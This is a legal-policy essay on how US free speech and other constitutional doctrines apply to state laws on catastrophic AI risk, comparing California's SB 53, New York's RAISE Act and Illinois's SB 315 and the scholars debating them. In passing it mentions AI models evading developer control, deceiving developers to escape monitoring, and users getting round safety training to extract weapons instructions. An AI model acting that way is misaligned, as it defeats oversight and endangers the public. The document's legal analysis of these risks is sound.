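# Constitutional Law and Catastrophic-Risk Arguments for Regulating AI

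## What courts weigh when a law rests on a disaster that has not happened

Several American states now regulate the most capable artificial intelligence systems based on a prediction that such a system could one day contribute to mass death or very large damage. The Constitution limits what a government may do, whatever its reason. It protects free speech, guarantees fair procedure to those whose liberty or property the state takes away, and divides power among legislatures, executives and courts. Lawyers disagree about how far a government may exceed those limits to prevent a disaster that has not happened and may never happen.

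Suppose a state forbids companies to release AI models that could give an untrained person real help in building a biological weapon. A developer sues because it wants to publish the weights of such a model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run and alter the model. Nobody has died from a weapon built with such a model, so the state's lawyers present test results and expert witnesses to show that somebody might. The developer's lawyers answer that this evidence is guesswork.

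Legislatures often wait for a disaster before regulating, so they rarely have to defend a law based on one that has not happened. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and that Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act on banking only after unemployment had peaked at 10% in the Great Recession. They fear that waiting could be ruinous with an AI system that is more intelligent than humans and pursues aims its makers did not intend, because society might not recover enough to legislate afterwards. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and want restrictions. Their paper is closer to a brief for the state than to a neutral survey, though much of it examines weak points in the state's case.

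### The power to prevent harm, and the rights that limit it

American states start from a strong position because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare that they can use before any harm occurs. A city can require fire exits in a theatre that has never burned. Congress has no such general power and must rely on a specific one in the Constitution, usually its power over interstate commerce.

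How much the state must prove depends mainly on what the law burdens. If a law burdens only ordinary business conduct, courts apply rational-basis review and uphold it if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court let Oklahoma stop opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, although the justices accepted that the rule might be needless and wasteful in many cases. The state needed only a plausible reason for the rule and did not have to show that anyone's eyes had been harmed.

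Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to several kinds of law, including those that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Such a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule requiring performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The city wanted to control the noise, regardless of what the performers sang.

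Courts reserve strict scrutiny for certain laws, such as those that single out speech by its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. Gilbert, Arizona, lost *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) because its sign code let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service.

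In the weapon case, both sides will argue early over whether publishing a model is more like shipping a product or publishing a manual. If it is like shipping a product, the state needs a plausible reason for the law, which it has. If it is like publishing a manual, the state may have to prove that the danger is real and that nothing milder than a ban would address it. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, and they concede that courts have not settled how it applies to software. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's election-deepfake laws on First Amendment grounds, reasoning that laws so broad could chill parody and satire.

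Judges would also distrust the imagined ban because it operates before anything is published. An order or licence rule that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, and American courts have long preferred to let people speak and deal with the consequences later. Mark and Scher expect judges to be harshest on a scheme that made AI research secret, which they think a court would presume unconstitutional unless the government could show a threat that is "direct, immediate, and irreparable". They are more hopeful about a licence for releasing models, because a licensing procedure can include safeguards for the applicant. Immediacy is the hard part of the test to meet when a disaster has no known date. The state can argue that a published model is beyond recall from the first day, but that shows an immediate loss of control, and the deaths may still be years away or never happen.

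Procedural due process requires the state to give a person notice, reasons and a hearing before, or soon after, it takes away liberty or property. It matters little in the example as it stands, since a legislature may generally ban a whole class of products without hearing each maker. It would matter much more if an official ordered one company to withdraw one model. Mark and Scher rate the due process risk of a licensing scheme as negligible, but still advise regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins. That advice is sensible because an unclear entitlement leaves more to litigate.

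Separation of powers concerns who made the decision. An agency has only the authority that a legislature has given it, and under the major questions doctrine a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before any federal agency could license AI models. The imagined ban avoids this problem because a state legislature enacted it. If the governor had instead announced it under an old consumer-protection statute, the developer could argue that he had no power to do so. A court would decide that question under state law, because the federal doctrine does not govern how a state divides its own powers.

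### Four meanings of "speculative"

When the developer's lawyers call the danger speculative, they may mean any of four things: that there is no record of it happening, that experts don't agree on its probability, that nobody has shown how the product would cause the harm, or that the harm lies far in the future. People often conflate these complaints, but one can easily be true without the others.

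Whether a harm has happened before, whether its cause is known and how soon it might occur are separate questions. No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear bomb in a city, and estimates of the likelihood differ widely, but the physics is undisputed and it could happen this year. When workers at a factory fall ill at three times the usual rate, the harm is already happening and the cases can be counted, but no one can trace the illness to the factory's product until the substance responsible is found. A canister of nuclear waste may leak in ten thousand years, and engineers can already trace step by step how water would reach it and corrode it.

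Each objection to a predicted disaster calls for different evidence, so the distinction between them matters in court. Tests and experiments can show how a harm could come about even when there is no record of it happening. Distance in time is a reason to ask whether the state could wait and learn more, but not a reason to disbelieve the danger. A missing probability is probably the most awkward gap for a judge, who has to weigh a burden that is certain against a benefit of unknown size. A court that insisted on a past example could never accept an argument about human extinction, however strong the other evidence, because extinction from any cause would be unprecedented.

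When Illinois adopted its AI safety law in July 2026, its sponsor in the state House, Daniel Didech, said that the harms were not theoretical. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), he cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an attack on a municipal water utility in which the attackers used AI systems. Both examples respond to the complaint that the law lacks a factual record, since smaller, related harms make a catastrophe easier to believe in. But they help less than he suggested, because the Illinois Act deals with much larger events that come about in particular ways, and a shooting that a chatbot merely inspired would not be one of them.

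### What the existing laws require

Laws aimed at catastrophic risk are a small part of AI legislation. According to a count that Curl and Rozenshtein cite, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision-making. Three states have so far legislated on catastrophic risk from frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and their laws have nearly the same wording.

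California came first with SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025. Its text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's making, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have played one of these parts:

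- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type. A model that only repeats a public textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the statute. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

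This wording is fairly permissive when set against the four complaints. It requires no precedent and names no probability or date. "Foreseeable" implies some causal story and "material" implies more than a trivial chance, but the statute specifies neither. The legislature's finding is also modest. The legislature recorded a "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", which would look thin as the factual basis for a ban. The threshold of 50 people is also far below an existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), so California can defend SB 53 without mentioning extinction.

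SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. By default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which include deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control. These incidents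 also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text, so descriptions from 2025 are unreliable. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The version that the New York State Legislature substituted copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties, and gives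 enforcement work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, uses the same definition and adds a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the audit as the step beyond California and New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the state would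 be requiring private actors to make "highly subjective determinations".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
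| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement on file before a large developer may operate | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least yearly |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of such models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere.

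These laws forbid little, which is the important fact for a constitutional challenge. They require plans, reports and, in Illinois, audits. No provision sets a level of safety that a model must reach or lets an official block a release for being too dangerous. The developer writes its own framework, and the state may seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer there may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither statute provides for refusing a statement because of what the model can do. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the state may impose only after notice and a hearing. Even mild duties can lead to a lawsuit, because a duty to publish compels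 a company to speak, and companies have challenged other disclosure laws on that ground.

Some laws and proposals include stronger controls. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the European Union's AI Act gives regulators powers that no American state has claimed over models. Mark and Scher discuss a federal regime in which a regulator must approve the training of a model, the release of its weights and paid access to it, much as regulators approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. They also consider letting the government classify AI research under rules like those in the Atomic Energy Act. With such controls, the state stops someone from acting because of a harm it predicts, so the main question in a court case becomes how good the prediction is.

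Lawyers and scholars hold four main views of what a predicted disaster can justify, and some hold more than one. On the speech-protection view, free speech law bars most controls that rest on speculative risk. On the ordinary-regulation view, AI safety rules govern conduct and products, as rules for cars or medicines do, and so will rarely face demanding review. On the deference view, courts should ask for less proof when the feared harm is vast and irreversible. On the procedural view, strong controls, even bans, are acceptable if Congress authorises them and the companies affected get reasons and a chance to seek review.

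## The case that free speech law bars controls built on speculative risk

In May 2023 hundreds of public figures signed a statement warning of the risk of human extinction from AI. Kogan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, argues that American regulators can do very little to act on that warning. In many important cases, he writes, the output of an advanced AI system is protected speech, and he thinks such systems "unlikely to present sufficient risk" to justify regulation that would otherwise violate the Constitution. He welcomes this limit because he expects that blocking unnecessary rules will help the country benefit from AI.

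Two other lawyers have worked out parts of the argument in detail. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, writing for the technology think tank TechFreedom, defends what chatbots produce. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, claims protection for the model itself. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The text that a language model produces is protected speech, and the model may be protected speech too.
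2. A rule against dangerous text, or against models that can produce it, singles out speech by its content.
3. Courts therefore apply strict scrutiny.
4. To pass, the government must prove that the harm is real and that no milder rule would prevent it.
5. A forecast of human extinction cannot supply that proof, because nothing like it has happened and experts do not agree on its probability.

If every step holds, the rule is void even if the legislature sincerely feared the disaster, but a state that defeats any one step has a good chance of saving its law. Not all of the writers defend every step. Barthold spends most of his discussion of actual bills on companion chatbots and professional advice. Paradis argues for strict scrutiny but adds that laws touching national security have sometimes survived it.

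### Whose speech it is

Barthold, who like Paradis does not claim that a machine has rights, relies first on the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court based its decision on the rights of Corliss Lamont, the addressee who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and not on any right of the publisher in China.

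*Smith v. California* (1959) supports the view that a law regulating a seller can be unconstitutional because of what it keeps from readers. The Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller who had been selling a book that a judge found obscene. It reasoned that a seller who is liable for every book on his shelves, including those he has never opened, will stock fewer books, leaving the public with fewer to read. Barthold reasons that pressure on an AI company would similarly limit what its users can read. This answers a possible objection that users have a right only to whatever remains after the state has regulated the company.

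The readers in these cases all wanted to read things written by people. Barthold replies that a text affects its reader wherever it came from, and that four justices once described the public's interest in a wide range of ideas as separate from the speaker's interest in self-expression. This argument reasonably extends the cases beyond what they decided. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* observes that First Amendment law, unlike copyright law, has no settled rule for when to protect machine output that lacks a meaningful human contribution. Salib (2024) rejects the first step altogether, arguing that nobody communicates anything when a model generates text.

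AI users may be speakers as well as readers. In the article featured in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* post, the professors Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson base their case for free speech protection on the rights of both a program's creators and its users, and think the users' rights probably matter more. Similarly, *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the free speech group FIRE, compares AI to the printing press and the camera as a tool people use to express themselves.

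Barthold argues that the developer has an editor's right, because it selects the training data, sets the model's objectives and decides what the model should refuse. When Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, people blamed Google and Google changed course. Barthold takes this as evidence that everyone understood the pictures as the company's expression. His argument is more convincing for those pictures than for a weapons recipe. A developer that trained its model to refuse requests for such recipes can hardly call one its own message when a user extracts it anyway. For the outputs that catastrophic-risk laws address, the free speech argument therefore has to rest mainly on the reader's right.

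Paradis argues that a language model's weights contain protected speech. He distinguishes the weights, which are data, from the algorithms that run on them, which are instructions. The weights encode the statistical properties of a huge body of writing that people chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. He therefore regards the weights as a curated collection of speech and the developer as its editor. He limits the claim to language models, and assumes that a model of how proteins fold gets only the protection that scientific data gets. So a state worried about biological weapons could restrict specialised biology models without facing this argument.

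Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein had already objected that no human writes or can read model weights. Paradis answers that all electronic speech needs decoding, including a song on a compact disc, and that courts protect music even though it states no definite idea. The disc is a weak comparison because it decodes into one recording, while the same weights can produce essays on both sides of any question. Paradis also concedes that language models abstract from their sources far more than ordinary compression does. His point about curation is better, since the Supreme Court has long protected the choices of people who select and arrange others' speech.

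### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

Barthold and Paradis both rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting the power of large social media companies to remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both. The Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional. It sent both cases back because the appeals courts had not examined the laws' full scope, as a court must when someone challenges a law as a whole.

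Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion then advised the lower courts that Facebook and YouTube make editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, when they apply their own standards to decide which posts appear in a main feed. It also said that a state may not override those choices to get a mix of views it prefers. Barthold admits that the ruling did not strictly need this passage, but he points out that a majority joined it and says lower courts are unlikely to ignore it.

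The passage concerned feeds of posts that people had written. Crowell & Moring's *Why High Court Social Media Ruling Will Be Hotly Debated* notes that the justices left mostly unanswered what an "expressive compilation" is and which platforms create one. Advocates sometimes ignore these questions. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) cited *Moody* beside the statement that AI outputs receive First Amendment protection, which the Court did not decide.

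The separate opinions show that the matter is still open. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote a concurrence, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces in part. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide which posts qualify. She asked, without answering, whether any human with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned that not everything a platform does is expression. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed only with the result. He asked whether decisions by AI programs that their makers do not fully understand are as expressive as decisions by people.

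Barrett's question has already influenced a case about a chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, citing the apparent lack of human choice behind the chatbot's words, and the parties later settled. Barthold thinks Conway turned Barrett's question into a rule. He says Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and a camera does much of a photographer's work. He thinks it is enough that a human made some choice along the way and that the end product is expressive. Photography is a good example for him, except that a photographer sees the picture before publishing it, while a developer does not see a chatbot's answer before the user does.

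### From protected speech to strict scrutiny

If courts accept that a chatbot's output is protected speech, a law that forbids it to explain how to culture a pathogen, but lets it explain how to bake bread, restricts speech based on its content. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* says that laws regulating a chatbot's message face strict scrutiny. A few categories of speech, such as incitement, true threats and obscenity, get no protection.

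Barthold anticipates the objection that a chatbot is a product and that states have always regulated product safety. He answers that books and films are products too, and that a state able to reclassify them as consumer goods could censor them. He accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. The concession on cybersecurity matters for catastrophic risk because thieves who steal a dangerous model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a rule requiring the developer to protect the weights doesn't restrict the model's output.

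Paradis makes a larger concession. He writes that for half a century courts have treated instructions more like conduct than like pure speech, applying the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card. Under that test, appeals courts have let governments punish people for spreading instructions on tax evasion, drug manufacture and murder for hire. Paradis accepts that a law forbidding AI systems to generate such instructions "would have doctrinal support". Instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands surely belong in the same category. He reserves strict scrutiny for laws on the size, development and release of language models, so on his account a narrow ban on weapons instructions might avoid strict scrutiny at step 3.

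*Moody* does not fill the gap. The Court never chose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because it thought the Texas law would fail either test. It thought so because Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias in online debate, an aim the Court has never accepted as valid. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy group EPIC, stresses that governments may still regulate curation for other, valid reasons. Preventing a mass poisoning would plainly be one of them.

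### Whether a forecast can be proof

Under strict scrutiny, the government must show evidence of an actual problem. California lacked such evidence in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when the Court struck down the state's limits on selling violent video games to minors. Kogan's conclusion depends on extending that requirement to the risk of human extinction. His phrase "unlikely to present sufficient risk" is a factual estimate made in March 2025. If the risk is larger than he supposed, or grows, the same free speech law could permit the regulation. A judge would have to hear evidence on what AI systems can do at the time of the lawsuit.

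Extinction is also the easiest risk to challenge, because all four complaints about speculative harm apply to it. But a state defending a ban aimed at much smaller disasters, on the scale of those in SB 53, could test whether a model gives untrained people real help with a pathogen. Step 5 is strong against a law supported only by a forecast of extinction, but much weaker against one based on measured capabilities.

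In a footnote, Barthold calls the concern about hostile superhuman AI too speculative to know what to do with, and compares it to the theoretical chance that a Bond villain secretly takes control of every major newspaper. If such an AI did appear, he says, people would have worse problems than the First Amendment, and a more powerful government would only make them worse. The comparison is a fair warning that a legal argument based on "it could happen" can also be used to justify controls on newspapers. But it depends on the evidence for both dangers being equally thin, which the two sides dispute. His remark about worse problems gives a legislature no reason to wait, since it wants its rule in place before such an AI exists.

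Step 4 also requires that no milder rule would work. FIRE says lawmakers should begin with existing law, because fraud is the same offense whether someone commits it with a pen or a keyboard, and it objects to laws that push developers to restrict what their models can do. This argument is persuasive for fraud, forgery and defamation, which are among the harms FIRE lists, because a victim can sue and a court can order payment. It is much less persuasive for a mass killing, because payment cannot restore the dead and the threat of prison may not deter someone who has already decided to commit one.

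### Outputs, weights and training compute

How much of the argument survives depends on what a law controls.

| | Rule on outputs | Rule on releasing weights | Limit on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict protected speech? | Probably, when people read the output | Disputed | Probably not directly |
| Does it single out content? | Yes, if it names forbidden subjects | Yes, if it names what a model must not be able to explain; no, if it goes by size | No, if it only counts operations |
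| Does strict scrutiny follow? | Usually; perhaps not for a narrow ban on criminal instructions | Only if weights are speech and the rule turns on content | Unlikely |
| Would a forecast of extinction be enough? | Probably not | Probably not under strict scrutiny | Perhaps, if only rational-basis review applies |

The argument is strongest against rules on outputs that people read. Two of the three dangers in SB 53's definition, unsupervised attacks and evasion of control, are actions by a system. For example, a model that breaks into a water utility's network is not informing anyone. Barthold accepts that AI agents could become so independent of human direction that no developer's editorial right would cover them. He would still protect the public's right to read what the agents write to each other, but that right would not stop a state from forbidding the break-in.

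The lawyers disagree most sharply about a rule on releasing weights. Paradis gives weights the strongest protection and algorithms a weaker one. Mark and Scher give algorithms more protection than weights, relying on a 1990s encryption case about an academic's code. No established precedent resolves the disagreement. The reader's right is also weaker here, because a developer that keeps its weights private can still let the public use the model through a website. Only people who want to alter the model or run it privately would lose something.

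A limit on training compute is even further from speech. Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment, but Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws on a model's size, as he would to a law on the resolution of images. The comparison probably weakens his argument, because a rule on resolution that applied regardless of what the images showed would resemble the control on volume in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, which the Court upheld under intermediate scrutiny.

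*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which Barthold cites, is a better precedent for developers. The Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers because it singled out the press and, through an exemption, fell on only a few large papers. Barthold says the state's goal was plainly to suppress expression, but the Court found no sign of a censorial motive apart from the structure of the tax. Developers could raise the same objection to a compute limit that only a handful of language-model companies ever reach. The state would answer that it counts operations because more computing power tends to produce more capable models, and that the limit applies equally to a model trained on protein data. That answer would probably be enough, unless the record showed that officials disliked the content of the models' output.

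## The case that safety rules govern conduct and products, not speech

Lawyers who hold the ordinary-regulation view think the free speech argument fails at its first step, because a language model's text and weights are nobody's speech. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* gives the fullest version of this view. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so he supports the laws he is defending. He applied the same reasoning to California's SB 1047 in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written with Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein for Lawfare.

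Under the version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024, the developer of a frontier model could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that the model had certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling someone to create a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise, it would have had to take precautions to stop users from putting the model to such uses. A developer probably can't keep precautions in place once it has published the weights, so the bill would have prevented the open release of some models. The legislature later changed the standard to one of unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting on policy grounds that it selected models by their cost and size rather than by the risks of their actual use. No court ruled on the bill.

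Salib accepts that safety rules will have to restrict the text a model produces. Nobody understands a model's weights well enough to write a law requiring safe ones, so regulators have to let a developer train a model, then test its output and attach consequences to the results. He thinks they will also need a margin for error, because users soon find prompts that get round a released model's safety training. A model that explains in testing how to make tear gas or rat poison may later explain how to make VX, a nerve agent. A rule with that margin would restrict some fairly harmless text, and he concedes that it might fail strict scrutiny. His case therefore depends on showing that strict scrutiny is the wrong test.

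### Why weights and outputs may be nobody's speech

The argument that weights are not speech starts from the objection, which Paradis tried to answer, that no human writes or can read them. According to Lawfare, leading experts needed months and extensive computing power even to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as communication when someone intends it to convey a particular message and viewers are likely to understand it. A file of weights seems to fail both tests. Critics of SB 1047 relied on the *Bernstein* line of cases from the 1990s, which treated code as speech, but people write and read source code.

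This argument is weak where it relies on weights being hard to read. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court said that expression doesn't need a particular message to be protected, since otherwise Jackson Pollock's paintings would go unprotected. Researchers may also learn to read weights more easily. The stronger point is that nobody wrote the weights, which would remain true even with better tools for reading them.

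AI outputs are a harder case because they look exactly like speech. Salib answers that a text is a person's speech only if that person is trying to say something with it. In the video game *Papers, Please*, the player checks passports for a totalitarian state, and the designer had to keep the scenes on that theme to make a point about such states. Chatbot makers instead want a system that can discuss anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message. Sometimes an output will match its makers' beliefs, but Salib compares this to a stopped watch, which is right twice a day only by coincidence.

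Developers train their models to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and Barthold argues that these choices give developers an editor's rights. Salib compares this training to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter says she loves her Aunt Jennifer, the mother has not said that she loves Jennifer too, and she may in fact dislike her. The comparison fits most chatbot output, but it fits less well if a company trains a model to take one side in politics, because the company then chose the message.

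Salib wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, so he does not answer the majority's account of editorial choice. But he distinguishes producing a text from adopting it. A company that reads a model's answer and posts it on its website has made the answer its own speech, and a rule about what the model may generate need not forbid such posting. A chatbot's answer goes straight to the user, so the company has no chance to adopt it.

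He treats users much the same way. Someone who asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo has not written the haiku, and the same is true if she asks a chatbot. It becomes her speech when she recites or posts it. He accepts an exception for a user who has a model repeat her own words, and suggests that safety laws could exempt such repetition with little loss.

That leaves the model and the company that owns it as possible speakers. The model has no constitutional rights, because American courts don't give them to non-humans, including a talking cat whose case reached a federal appeals court in 1983. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people who own it, work for it or deal with it. Salib argues that if none of those people is speaking, the company isn't either.

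### The weaker protection for tools

The First Amendment still places some limits on AI regulation. Lawfare's three contributors agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They regard a general model as a tool that people use to compose or send their own expression, and courts protect such tools less than expression itself. In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), demonstrators wanted to sleep in parks near the White House to draw attention to homelessness. The Court let the government enforce its camping ban there because the ban protected the parks and left the demonstrators other ways to make their point.

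Volokh, Lemley and Henderson think a tool for speaking should get full protection, as the internet does. Salib rejects that, but one of his examples complicates his argument. He lists paper and ink among the tools, and the Court struck down a tax on both in *Minneapolis Star*. Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas the camping rule applied to everyone in the park. A state that calls a model a tool therefore still has to show that it is not targeting a few speakers.

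### The *O'Brien* test applied to a release rule

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against destroying the cards. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). It reasoned that the government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever anyone meant by burning one. Under the test from that case, a rule that burdens expression incidentally is valid if it meets four conditions:

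1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The rule restricts expression no more than is essential to further the interest.

Courts apply the last condition less strictly than it sounds, since intermediate scrutiny does not demand the mildest rule available.

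Suppose California required experts to test each new frontier model by trying to get it to help design a mass-casualty weapon. If the model helped, the developer could not release it without effective safeguards. Lawfare concludes that a similar rule for biological weapons would be constitutional.

California clearly has the power to enact the rule, since protecting life is the core of the police power. Its interest is also substantial, because the Court has accepted much smaller ones, such as preventing petty crime and keeping broadcast television available. Whether the rule furthers that interest is a question of fact. California is in a better position than a state relying on a forecast, because its rule applies only to a model that has already helped in a test. The developer could still reply that the design would not work or that any chemistry student could find it in a library.

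The third condition is the hardest to meet. A tester has to read a model's answer to know whether the model failed, which makes the rule look like one about content. Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning law that kept cinemas showing sexual films away from homes and schools. The law singled out cinemas by what they showed, but the city's aim was to prevent the crime it expected around them. California's aim would similarly be to prevent the deaths that a weapon could cause. The state would not object to a model that discussed bioterrorism or even argued for it.

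A developer has two good answers. First, in *Reed* (2015), a case about signs, the Court said that a law which singles out content on its face gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motives are innocent, and the *Renton* approach may not extend far beyond sex businesses. Second, a written weapon design is dangerous because a reader can understand and follow it, whereas burning a draft card destroys a government document even if no one understands the protest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned advice to foreign terrorist groups, the Court refused to apply *O'Brien* for roughly that reason, although it upheld the law. The state's argument is much stronger if a model can order the materials and run the laboratory equipment itself, because the harm then doesn't depend on anyone reading the output.

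The Lawfare article has a fallback argument for the written design. The Court has long allowed restrictions on some speech that is very dangerous or integral to a crime, and according to the article, hazardous outputs would almost certainly qualify. If that is right, California could lose the argument over *O'Brien* and still keep its rule.

The rule fares better on the fourth condition than a ban on discussing chemistry would, because it deals with material help towards a weapon and lets the developer release the model once the safeguards work. People could still write and publish by every other means and use other models. The margin for error is harder to defend. A court might accept a test that also fails a model for explaining a closely related poison, if the state showed that such models soon explain the deadlier one, but it would be less likely to accept a test that fails a model for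 explaining how bleach works.

At the time of the Lawfare article, no developer had a reliable way to stop users from getting round safeguards, so a dangerous model might have had to go unreleased. The article accepts this result, comparing it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But it says the policy would fail even the lenient test if the regulator rejected every safety certificate without reading it, or purposely set the standard so high that no developer could ever meet it, because neither approach would be well tailored to preventing disasters.

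These limits are sensible but may be hard to enforce. If no developer can meet a standard, the regulator will refuse every developer, whether the standard was designed to be impossible or the engineering is not yet good enough. To tell the two cases apart, a judge would need the regulator's reasons and the test results, and would probably want to know whether a developer could ever pass by improving its safeguards.

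### The reader's right to receive information

The arguments so far concern speakers, and the main objection to them is that readers have a right to receive information no matter who produced it. Barthold bases this objection on *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda in the mail. Salib agrees that readers have this right but argues that it is weak when the speaker has no rights of its own.

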